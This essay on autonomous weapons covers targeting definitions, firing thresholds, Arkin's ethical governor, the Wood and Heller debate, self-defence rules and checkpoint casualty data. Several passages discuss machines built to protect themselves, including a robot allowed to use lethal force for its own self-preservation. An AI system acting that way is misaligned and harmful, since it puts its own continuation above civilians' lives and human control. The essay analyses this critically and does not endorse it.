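# Competitive pressure and the erosion of built-in restraint in autonomous weapons

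## What is built-in restraint in a weapon?

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Built-in restraint is any feature of a weapon's design that makes it hold fire, such as a high standard of certainty before firing or a requirement that a human approve the shot.

Suppose four soldiers are guarding a checkpoint at dusk. A car speeds toward them and does not slow down when they wave. The driver may be a suicide bomber, but he may also have bad brakes or a sick child in the back seat, or he may not have seen them. The soldiers have a few seconds to decide whether to fire, which could kill innocent people, or wait, which would get them killed if the car carries a bomb. Now suppose an armed machine takes their place and the soldiers move half a kilometre down the road. Nobody knows any more about the car, but if no one else is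 nearby, the worst outcome of waiting is the loss of the machine.

Frank Sauer reports in *Stopping Killer Robots* that some people think machines could be safer for civilians than soldiers are, because a machine has no instinct for self-preservation and so could delay returning fire. A weapon's safety margin is the extra caution it can exercise because no one dies if it is destroyed. If hostile drivers learn that the machine waits, they can ram it, disable it or haul it away, which gives its owner a reason to make it protect itself, perhaps by shooting sooner. It is unclear whether designers will keep the safety margin once opponents exploit it, or remove it to protect their machines.

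The checkpoint is hypothetical, but autonomous weapons have already killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024 and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die this way. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to an autonomous weapon. Such uses are still unusual. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them. Those conditions are very different from a checkpoint on a road that families use.

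### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. At the checkpoint, an autonomous machine would pick out the car and open fire without any human having chosen the target. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. If a soldier watches the machine's camera feed with a thumb on an abort button, the machine is still autonomous, because it fires if the soldier does nothing.

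A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. For example, the weapon may spot a car and draw a soldier's attention to it, but the soldier must mark the car on a screen before the weapon can engage it. The weapon may then track the car, aim, and even time the shot by itself.

That choice can cover a group of targets. The directive allows an operator to select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one at a time, it is hard to say that a human selected what they hit.

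A remotely piloted system, which the directive calls a "remotely operated platform", is a crewless vehicle whose movements and weapons are controlled by a distant human. Its owner can lose it without losing a life, so it also has a safety margin. The label concerns where the human sits, so one vehicle can fall under two headings. For example, a remotely piloted boat might carry an autonomous gun to defend itself. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the directive now permits this without special approval if an operator supervises the gun and its targets are equipment.

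These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders an update of the directive, and Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about it. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a different wording, which defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating it, with loss of life as the result. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the reference to capability broadens the scope significantly. The US category of semi-autonomous weapons depends instead on what the owner intends a weapon to do. A drone that could pick its own targets, but whose owner always has an operator pick them, might therefore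 count as autonomous under the UN wording and semi-autonomous under the US directive.

### Restraint in the machine and restraint in orders

Something close to that drone already exists. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can run an entire mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage. Both the drone's design and the procedure its users follow restrain the Altius. These two kinds of restraint come under pressure in different ways, so it helps to distinguish them.

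A machine's most basic restraint is a certainty requirement. Its recognition software compares sensor data with patterns it has learned and estimates the probability that a target is hostile. The machine fires if that probability is above its firing threshold. If the software gives a car a 70 percent chance of being hostile, the machine shoots with a threshold of 60 percent but waits for more evidence with a threshold of 95 percent. If the estimates are sound, about thirty of every hundred cars that score 70 percent are harmless. A machine with the 95 percent threshold would hit no more than about five harmless cars for every hundred it fired on, though it would also let more attackers through.

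A strict threshold is only as reliable as the estimate it is applied to. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all agreed, so Ramos authorised fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were among the wounded. A machine that computed 99 percent from the same inputs would have fired even with a strict threshold. Ramos accepts that software which flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, but he objects to letting software decide. A child crouching by the roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and in his view soldiers work out which by inferring intent, something he thinks AI cannot do. One officer's mistake cannot settle whether he is right about that.

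A designer can also give a human operator control over firing. An approval step prevents the weapon from firing until the operator agrees, while an abort command lets the operator stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. The difference matters most when the radio link fails, because a weapon that needs approval stops firing, but one that only accepts an abort command may continue.

Limits on area and time are cruder and do not require the machine to identify what its sensors detect. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with its operator's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask for further input. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, takes this to rule out weapons with no bounds in time and geography. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for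 the UN weapons talks, mentions a simpler device, a vehicle gun mount with programmable no-fire zones. Limits of this kind can be almost the only restraint a weapon has. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker whom Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes on the Bakhmut attack, said of the area selected for the swarm that "we know everything will be dead" there. On that description, anyone who strayed inside the area had little protection.

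Restraint in orders depends on the people who carry them out. Human Rights Watch (2026) defines rules of engagement as official directives that tell military forces when, where, how and against whom they may use force. An order to fire warning shots before shooting at a car is this kind of restraint. It works only if a frightened soldier remembers and obeys it in the few seconds available. A threshold in software operates the same way at every checkpoint, every night, but a soldier can notice a case that nobody foresaw.

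Orders can also change quickly. In March 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained publicly of "stupid rules of engagement". Restraint built into a machine may be no more durable. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Those engineers could probably lower a firing threshold just as fast. The Pentagon also balances restraint against the mission. Under its definition of "failure", minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean never engaging targets. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and repeated losses of machines may change a commander's decision.

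### Three grades of self-protection

Self-protection is anything a machine does to avoid destruction, capture or interference. The mildest form is evasion. For example, as the car approaches, the checkpoint machine might reverse behind a concrete barrier and watch from there.

A second grade of restraint is resistance to capture or tampering. A machine might lock its gun and erase its software when a stranger forces open the casing. The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms in both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, suited to the harm that could result from an unintended engagement or outside interference. The owner and the public mostly share an interest in this kind of restraint, since a thief could point a stolen weapon at anyone.

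Return fire, the most dangerous grade of self-protection, uses force against the supposed threat. Armed forces have had automatic versions for years. Close-in weapon systems, which are rapid-firing guns typically mounted on warships, shoot down incoming missiles, and active protection systems defend armoured vehicles against rockets and similar projectiles. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 nations with defensive weapons that had human-supervised autonomous modes. The ICRC notes that users of such systems can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary.

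These systems fire at materiel targets, the US military's term for equipment as opposed to people. That distinction is less reassuring at a checkpoint than at sea, because materiel includes vehicles, according to Scharre, and a car at a checkpoint has a driver in it.

Only return fire endangers bystanders directly. Suppose the machine mistakes a harmless family's car for a threat. If it backs away, it leaves its post for a few minutes, and if it locks its gun, a technician has to come and unlock it. If it fires, the family dies. Mistaken evasion and tamper resistance therefore mainly harm the owner, while mistaken return fire harms the people in front of the gun. The distinction has exceptions, since a heavy vehicle that reverses in a hurry can run someone over, and an anti-tamper charge that explodes in an intruder's hands is really a form of return fire. Even a justified shot at a missile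 carries some risk, because rounds that miss must land somewhere. The United States paper notes that anti-aircraft guns often use self-destructing ammunition for this reason.

Return fire also conflicts with the certainty requirement. A machine that backs away can keep its 95 percent threshold and collect more evidence from behind the barrier, but one that has to stop the car before being hit must shoot on whatever evidence it has by then, even if it is less than 95 percent certain.

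### Three duties under the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on attackers. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a person must be presumed a civilian in cases of doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, so it may be unlawful to attack an enemy combatant in a crowded market. Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. The United States paper lists the choice of weapon, aim point and angle of attack as examples, and notes that soldiers who must respond at once to enemy fire have less time for such steps.

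These duties still apply when a weapon fires in self-defence. The ICRC points out that the protocol counts both defensive and offensive violence as attacks, so every strike by an autonomous weapon must meet the same rules. The duties set no numerical threshold, and the ICRC argues that nobody can reduce the judgement of whether a person is a civilian to a formula or a value in a weapon's software. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he steals for personal gain, but if he means to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. A camera might record the same theft in both cases. Surrender is also hard to detect, because a soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. If the ICRC is right, an engineer's choice of a 95 percent threshold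 does not by itself satisfy the law.

The ICRC also holds that, because no human picks the particular target, a commander must judge before activating the weapon whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. A commander who activates one at noon at a checkpoint on a public road would have to judge then whether any strike on a car arriving at dusk would be lawful.

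## Why might a machine hold its fire longer than a soldier?

A machine at a checkpoint might hold its fire longer than a soldier would because soldiers risk their lives by waiting, whereas the machine risks only itself. Some researchers add that fear and exhaustion impair soldiers' judgment, which would be a separate advantage for the machine.

### Arkin's argument

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research on the subject the US Army funded, gives six reasons why robots might one day treat civilians better than soldiers do. The first is that they can act conservatively. A robot does not have to protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at, because its designers need not give it self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", and a commander can sacrifice it without reservation. So it has no need to shoot before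 it has identified a target. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin adds that robots could follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and accept risk on behalf of civilians. Soldiers learn to do this too, he writes, but some find it difficult in practice.

Arkin also argues that robots may have better sensors, combine more information before firing, feel no anger, and report abuses by the soldiers around them. They may also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information to fit the story they already believe. Arkin cites this as a partial cause of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Of Arkin's reasons, only the ability to act conservatively depends on whether anyone minds losing the robot. That ability also applies to remotely piloted aircraft, so their record offers a partial test.

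Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 US Surgeon General's survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting or kicking them unnecessarily, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those who were angry or had lost a team member tended to behave worse. The survey supports Arkin's point about anger better than his point about caution, because kicking a civilian is a different failing from firing too soon at an approaching car.

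Arkin thinks robots can eventually outperform soldiers in obeying the law of war, "but not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He expects the first successes in narrow situations in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency, where fighters mix with civilians. On this view, it would be a long time before robots could outperform soldiers at the checkpoint.

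### How the design withholds fire

Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed software to put this caution into practice and tested a prototype in simulation. The software's central component, the ethical governor, is named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, so every lethal action must pass a second check.

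Suppose the robot's control software proposes firing at the car. The robot's sensors have classified the car as hostile and given that label a degree of certainty. The governor compares that certainty with a threshold that someone set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot is not allowed to fire, but it can move or take other steps to learn more.

If the certainty is high enough, the governor checks the shot against a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking targets close to a cultural landmark. A single violation blocks the shot. The governor then looks for an obligation, a rule for this mission that requires lethal force in this situation. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire even though nothing forbids the shot. Whether the robot may shoot to save itself therefore seems to depend on whether somebody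 writes that into its rules of engagement.

A shot that passes both checks must also be proportionate. The software searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would stop the target with the least harm to its surroundings. If that harm would still be too great for the target's military importance, the software tries a less powerful weapon, and if every option would do too much harm, the robot does not fire.

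The design protects some of these restraints better than others. Changing the stored law of war requires special two-key permission, but staff set the certainty threshold anew for each mission. That threshold, which determines how readily the robot fires, would therefore be among the easiest things to change. The scheme also assumes that the robot can tell combatants from civilians and estimate its own certainty. Arkin lists better target discrimination among the "daunting problems" that remain.

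### Deriving the threshold

The design does not specify what the threshold should be. A short calculation shows why the right threshold might differ so much between soldiers and a robot.

Let p be the probability that the car is hostile and C the cost of killing a civilian. Let L be the value of the unit at the checkpoint, whether that is a group of soldiers or a robot, and let q be the chance that waiting loses the unit if the car is hostile. Waiting is a mistake only if the car is hostile and the attack succeeds, so its expected cost is p × q × L. Firing is a mistake only if the car is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Firing is the better choice when

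p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms that contain p to the left gives p × (C + qL) > C, so the firing threshold is

C / (C + qL)

Suppose that one civilian death has a cost of 1 (C = 1) and that a hostile car destroys the unit half the time if nobody fires (q = 0.5). If the unit is four soldiers whose lives count the same as a civilian's, L = 4 and their threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. They would fire at a car that was probably harmless, and two out of three cars exactly at the threshold would be harmless.

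For the robot, let L = 0.05, which means that losing twenty robots is as bad as killing one civilian. Its threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.025), or about 0.98. If the car is 70 percent likely to be hostile, the soldiers should fire and the robot should wait, even though both have the same evidence and value the driver's life equally. The soldiers need odds of only one to two that the car is hostile, while the robot needs forty to one.

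The gap does not depend much on the particular numbers:

| Situation | Threshold for four soldiers | Threshold for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| One civilian at risk, q = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| One civilian at risk, q = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| One civilian at risk, q = 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Four civilians at risk, q = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The soldiers' threshold for firing varies widely with the danger they are in, while the robot's hardly changes. The robot should hold its fire until its confidence reaches 95 percent, even if it is certain to be destroyed by waiting.

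The model omits the law, which does not let soldiers fire merely because the calculation favours it. It also assumes that p is a sound estimate and includes only two choices, although a unit might retreat, fire a warning shot or aim at the tyres. Finally, it treats the decision as a single moment. A unit that waits one more second may see something that settles the question, which makes waiting more valuable than the formula suggests. Waiting that extra second endangers a soldier, whereas a robot's owner faces a small chance of losing some equipment.

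Other people at the scene matter even more. If the robot is guarding a barracks with forty people inside, and a bomb that destroys the robot would kill them too, L is 40.05 and the threshold falls from 0.98 to about 0.05. A robot has a safety margin only while nobody depends on it for protection. L can also change over time, for instance if opponents learn to exploit a machine that waits.

### Does a patient machine need to kill?

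The formula also gives no weight to an attacker's death. The philosopher Nathan Wood's objection to lethal robots, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, shows why this matters. For the sake of argument, he grants Arkin's hopes that a robot could aim better than any soldier, process information faster and accept more risk. If it cannot tell whether someone is a fighter or a child with a toy gun, it can go closer, which nobody could reasonably ask of a soldier. Wood accepts that losing an expensive machine matters morally, because the money spent replacing it could have helped people elsewhere, but he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh a human life.

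Wood argues that a machine with those abilities has little need to kill. An army wins by making enemy soldiers unable to fight, which a wound usually does, and the robot can take the time and risk needed to shoot someone in the leg. Wood also borrows a whimsical example from the engineer John Canning, whose "dream machine" would take a combatant's rifle, saw it in half, hand back the pieces and wish him a nice day.

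The threshold formula can include Wood's concern by counting the killing of an attacker as a harm too, H. Firing then makes sense only if p × q × L is greater than (1 − p) × C + p × H. For the robot, q × L is 0.025, so if an attacker's death counts even a fortieth as much as a civilian's, the robot should never kill to save itself, no matter how certain it is. If an attacker's life counts as much as anyone else's, the soldiers' threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.5, but they may still shoot.

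Wood bases his own argument on the law instead. Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, states that disabling the enemy's men is enough. Soldiers may lawfully target enemy combatants without first trying to wound them, but Wood argues that an autonomous weapon is a weapon and not a soldier, so the stricter rules on weapon design apply to it. He thinks building a robot to kill would break those rules if it could disable people just as effectively without aiming to kill.

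Wood admits that he has no direct response to someone who thinks lethal machines would fight better. If they do, his objection from necessity fails. He relies instead on Article 36 of the protocol, which obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. He argues that states must demonstrate the military advantage of such a weapon before they deploy it, and must also show that the machine has to make the lethal decision itself rather than request permission from a human. If nobody answered in time, the machine could still use force that was not expected to be lethal. Wood accepts that civilians or friendly troops might sometimes die because of this caution.

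Wood's argument works best when the robot is alone. A bullet in the driver's leg may not stop a car bomb, but a robot protecting nobody can let the car approach. If the robot is guarding the barracks, wounding the driver may be much less effective than killing him, and Wood's concession applies. Shots at the legs also kill some people, as he acknowledges, especially where medical care is poor.

### Heller and his critics

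Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, defended autonomous weapons in his 2023 paper *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He contends that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly under fire. In one of his examples, an enemy soldier fakes surrender by putting down his rifle, then reaches for it again as troops come within range. Heller sees no reason why a machine should be worse than a person at recognising that movement. Because a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, he thinks it "would almost certainly wait longer" and gather more information before opening fire. He infers this from the absence of the instinct and cites no test of it.

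Heller's experimental evidence is about people. In one study he describes, researchers made police officers anxious and asked them to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. Wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20 percent. In another, infantry soldiers on a realistic course shot at more targets, both friend and foe, when they were under high stress, which the researchers attributed to the desire for self-preservation. The infantry result fits the threshold model well, since soldiers with a lower threshold for firing would shoot at more of both. If stress had only made them worse at telling friend from foe, they would probably have shot at more friends but fewer enemies.

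Tiredness also leads to mistakes. Heller cites a study in which 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 percent more likely to shoot at a target in error. In another, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people who could not be positively identified as combatants. Robots avoid errors of this kind because they do not get tired, whether or not they are expendable. But if designers made robots protect themselves, they would remove the reason for robots to wait longer before firing.

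Waiting helps only if the machine can use what it sees in the meantime. Human Rights Watch describes a hypothetical case in which a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller concedes that a human would understand the scene better than a machine if the guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing to show it was a game. He then asks what a real soldier might do if the children were fifteen and the soldier was terrified, had not slept for thirty-six hours and had recently watched a friend die. That soldier could easily shoot. A robot with a confidence threshold of 0.98 might spare the children without understanding the game, because its confidence stayed below the threshold, but it would still kill them if its software made a confident mistake.

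A high threshold also does not protect an enemy whom the machine has identified correctly. Heller retells a story from Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather in full view and decided to scare him away instead of killing him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man's friends would now learn where the trenches were. Heller thinks such mercy is too rare to matter much, and cites figures from Vietnam suggesting that about 90 percent of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. Arkin cites US Army interviews with 400 men from the Second World War, of whom only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had had the opportunity. Neither figure measures how often soldiers held their fire out of pity, which a machine that follows a threshold would never do.

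Heller wants people to make the important decisions before the fighting starts, when they have time to think. They would choose lawful types of target and certify that the weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers could. He argues that if an autonomous weapon would reduce civilian casualties, the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I would require a state to use it. He has little faith in operators who supervise a weapon during combat, because studies show that people tend to accept a computer's recommendation, especially when time is short. This tendency is also a problem for Wood's proposal, because a robot that asks permission to kill gives little protection if the human nearly always agrees.

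Schwarz and Renic, a political theorist and an ethicist of war, replied to Heller in the same journal in 2025. They agree that human supervision does not solve every problem, but they think Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. They would judge autonomous weapons by how armed forces use them. Their main example is Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI to find and propose targets. A person using it could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They say speed and volume come first in such systems.

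They do not directly address Heller's point about waiting, but the example is relevant to it. A military that buys AI to strike faster may not want a machine that waits. Still, Maven helps staff work through lists of targets, which is quite different from guarding a road, and a human approved each strike. The example is therefore better evidence of what armed forces value than of how a robot at a checkpoint would behave.

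Schwarz and Renic also question Heller's evidence that machines can recognise what they see. Heller cites a Chinese company's system that classifies photographs of consumer products with 94.78 percent accuracy, and a weapon detector that recognises some kinds of gun with nearly 95 percent certainty. Schwarz and Renic point out that the second figure comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

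Even an accurate detector can leave a lot of doubt about whether a particular person is armed. Suppose one in a hundred people who approach the checkpoint is armed, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both armed and unarmed people. Of 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 who were armed and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 who were not. Someone it flagged would have only a 16 percent chance of being armed. If the detector were right 99 percent of the time, the chance would rise to 50 percent. That is above the soldiers' threshold of 0.33 but far below the robot's 0.98. A robot with such a high threshold would need much more evidence than a detector's alarm, and where attackers are rare it might almost never fire.

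Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will behave better than humans in battle "an article of faith". Heller makes a similar charge against them in the title of his closing rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

Heller's prediction that a machine would wait longer assumes that it has no drive to protect itself, but designers could give it one. Arkin argued that robots could do without such a drive, but an earlier paper he wrote with his colleague Lilia Moshkina, *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, describes an autonomous robot that decides on lethal force without human consent at that moment, either to support a mission or "for the robot's own self-preservation". Arkin and Moshkina deliberately took no position on whether such a robot would be appropriate. They were surveying roboticists about what they would accept, and planned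 to ask soldiers, policymakers and the public too.

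## When may soldiers fire in self-defence?

Anyone who fields a robot that can kill to preserve itself, like the one Arkin and Moshkina described, will have to decide when it may do so. The nearest existing model is the rule on when soldiers may fire in self-defence. In the US armed forces that rule is broad, and most limits on a mission do not narrow it.

According to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), rules of engagement combine national policy, the needs of the mission and the law. Commanders can tighten them for a campaign, for example by restricting air strikes on houses, but under the standing rules that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. If a general bans firing at cars in a certain town, a patrol may still fire at a car it believes is about to attack. According to a Navy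 training text, *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security*, even an agreement with a host country cannot limit this right. The 2005 rules are still the baseline, according to *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026).

As an exception to this right, a unit's commander can order individual soldiers to hold their fire, so the restraint depends on the officer present. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017), a study of how four armies used self-defence in Afghanistan, reports that some American commanders there may have given such orders.

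### Hostile act, hostile intent and "imminent"

A hostile act or hostile intent triggers the right of self-defence. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against other people or property designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. Shooting at a US checkpoint is a hostile act, and pointing a rifle at it shows hostile intent.

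The 2005 rules define "imminent" more broadly than everyday English, in which it means about to happen. Under the rules, the word "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", a phrase missing from the four previous versions. Soldiers must judge whether an attack is imminent from all the facts they know at the time, and the rules set no limit on how far off it may be. A military lawyer quoted in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) thought that, read literally, the definition "almost goes to infinity". A German commander gave Gaston the example of a known bomb-maker assembling a device in a rural area, several days before it could reach any troops. The commander said Americans would consider the bomb-maker a lawful target but Germans would not.

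Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportional. Troops should try to defuse the situation if they have time, but they do not have to. They may use more force than the attacker did if they need it to respond decisively. Proportionality here compares the response with the threat, and is separate from the law of war's proportionality test, which concerns harm to civilians.

The law of war hardly mentions individual self-defence, as the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* points out. The idea comes mainly from human rights law and domestic criminal law. Gaston worries that self-defence has become a separate justification for force, with looser standards. A soldier looking for hostile intent asks whether a person seems about to attack, and when in doubt may fire rather than presume the person is a civilian.

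### From a shout to a shot

Escalation-of-force procedures are the steps soldiers take to work out whether someone approaching is a threat and, if necessary, to stop that person. Graham Phillips, a US Army sergeant who served in Iraq, told the Harvard clinic how his unit dealt with cars that did not stop at a checkpoint. The soldiers shone the laser pointers on their weapons at the ground in front of the car and then at the windscreen, which usually got the driver to stop. If the car kept coming, they fired a warning shot to one side, then shot at the engine block, and finally at the windscreen.

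Soldiers learned the general sequence as the "5 Ss":

1. Shout, or use hand signals or an air horn.
2. Shock the person with something non-lethal, such as a dazzling laser or a spotlight.
3. Show the weapon and the intention to use it.
4. Take a split second to observe and reassess the threat.
5. Shoot to disable or eliminate it.

An earlier version of the list was for choosing proportionate force after a soldier had recognised hostile intent. The later version is for judging whether that intent exists, so the driver's reaction to each warning becomes evidence. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in six seconds, which leaves little time to gather that evidence. Soldiers in a convoy are moving too, and a driver who only wants to overtake them may look like an attacker.

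One Army lawyer told the clinic that if a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, soldiers usually assume "they've seen my shot, they know my rules" and that the driver is breaking them on purpose. But soldiers also told the clinic about drivers who had faulty brakes, were not wearing their glasses, were drunk or on the phone, could not hear the shots, or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. One officer estimated that nine times out of ten, people who came too close just weren't paying attention.

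Repeating a warning helps less if some innocent drivers are unable to stop. Suppose 1,000 cars approach too fast and ten of them carry bombs. If every bomber ignores the first warning and 5 percent of innocent drivers fail to stop, about 50 innocent cars keep coming along with the ten bombers. Each of these cars then has a 17 percent chance of being hostile. If a second warning also stopped 95 percent of the remaining innocent drivers, only two or three would keep coming, and the chance would rise to about 80 percent. But if half of those 50 drivers cannot stop, for example because their brakes have failed, about 26 innocent cars remain after the second warning and the chance is only 28 percent. That is below even the 33 percent threshold calculated earlier for four soldiers defending themselves.

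*Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019) reviews 154 declassified reports of checkpoint and similar incidents. Investigators concluded that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 cases and broken them in five. In one case soldiers shot a man after mistaking the potato he was holding for a grenade. In another they pursued and shot a man who had made a "suspicious U-turn", and in a third they killed a three-year-old boy in a taxi that was going unusually fast. Gregory doubts that clearer rules would be enough, because soldiers rely on feelings and intuitions that racial and gendered assumptions shape before anyone arrives at the checkpoint. A machine would not act out of fear, but software trained on soldiers' past judgements could learn the same assumptions.

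### What the shootings cost

The Harvard clinic interviewed about 50 people for its study, including serving soldiers, veterans who had deployed to Afghanistan or Iraq between 2001 and 2011, military lawyers and embedded journalists. It also analysed military rules and directives, and casualty figures from the United Nations, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan and the Pentagon.

They found that air strikes, searches (including night raids) and escalation-of-force incidents killed 2,050 civilians in Afghanistan from 2008 through 2013. That was about 70 percent of the civilian deaths that the UN attributed to the Afghan government's forces and their international allies, although the Taliban and other insurgents killed more civilians overall. Air strikes caused 1,513 of the 2,050 deaths and escalation of force only 205. All three kinds of operation often depend on judgements of hostile intent,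 but the total does not show how many of those judgements were mistaken, and no public report does. The US Army's lessons-learned centre did find, however, that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan occurred in engagements based on self-defence.

The clinic recommended that the US military narrow its definition of "imminent" and make judgements of hostile intent less subjective. As one model, it suggested testing whether a person has both the capability to do serious harm and a demonstrated intention to do it. The Joint Chiefs had included a similar test in their 2005 rules for operations inside the United States, but left it out of the rules for combat abroad. Such a test might help less at a checkpoint, since almost any car could carry a bomb. The clinic also wanted guidance that would last beyond a single campaign, training based on real mistakes, and teams to track civilian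 casualties.

The UN's figures for Afghanistan show how deaths in escalation-of-force incidents changed:

| Year | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 41 |
| 2009 | 36 |
| 2010 | 45 |
| 2011 | 38 |
| 2012 | 14 |
| 2013 | 31 |

*Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) reports that civilian casualties from such incidents fell by 50 percent after commanders issued directives meant to spare soldiers from having to fire at oncoming vehicles. It takes that figure from a 2011 article and gives no years or counts for it. The UN's numbers show no such fall by 2011, and a news report republished by Global Policy Forum found that convoy and checkpoint shootings had not dropped off despite new rules from General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in 2009. In the New York Times' *Shootings of Afghans on rise at checkpoints*, American officials even described a steep rise. Both sets of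 figures could still be right, because the 50 percent includes injuries and seems to cover only the international force, whereas the UN counted deaths and included those that Afghan forces caused.

The clearest improvement came in 2012, when the international force issued new standard procedures and deaths fell by 63 percent. The UN thought the drop suggested that troops were trying harder to distinguish civilians from real threats and to use non-lethal alternatives. Deaths more than doubled in 2013, but Afghan forces caused most of them. The counts are also not adjusted for how many troops were deployed or how often they went out, so better procedures may not explain the whole drop in 2012.

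Gregory reports that soldiers at coalition checkpoints in Iraq were at one point killing or wounding an average of one civilian a day. The figure comes from a bad period, so it cannot show how much later procedures helped.

### How allies drew the line

NATO's rules define "imminent" as "manifest, instant and overwhelming", which is much narrower than the American definition. Gaston compared the United States with Britain, France and Germany, drawing on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. The three European countries base a soldier's right of self-defence on domestic criminal law and generally limit it to an attack that is under way or about to begin. Their troops could sometimes fire at more ambiguous threats, but this counted as offensive force, so commanders could withhold permission. In Australia, too, a ship's rules of engagement may cancel or modify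 its captain's right of unit self-defence, according to an article published by the Royal Australian Navy.

In July 2007 Britain put its troops in Afghanistan under peacekeeping rules that mostly limited them to self-defence. Soldiers who had served earlier in the war said they could generally fire first when they saw a threat. Under the new rules, one soldier recalled seeing three men walk past with a rifle, a radio and a mortar. His unit asked to fire and was refused. He explained that a rifle pointed at the ground was not an imminent threat but could become one if its angle changed by a few degrees.

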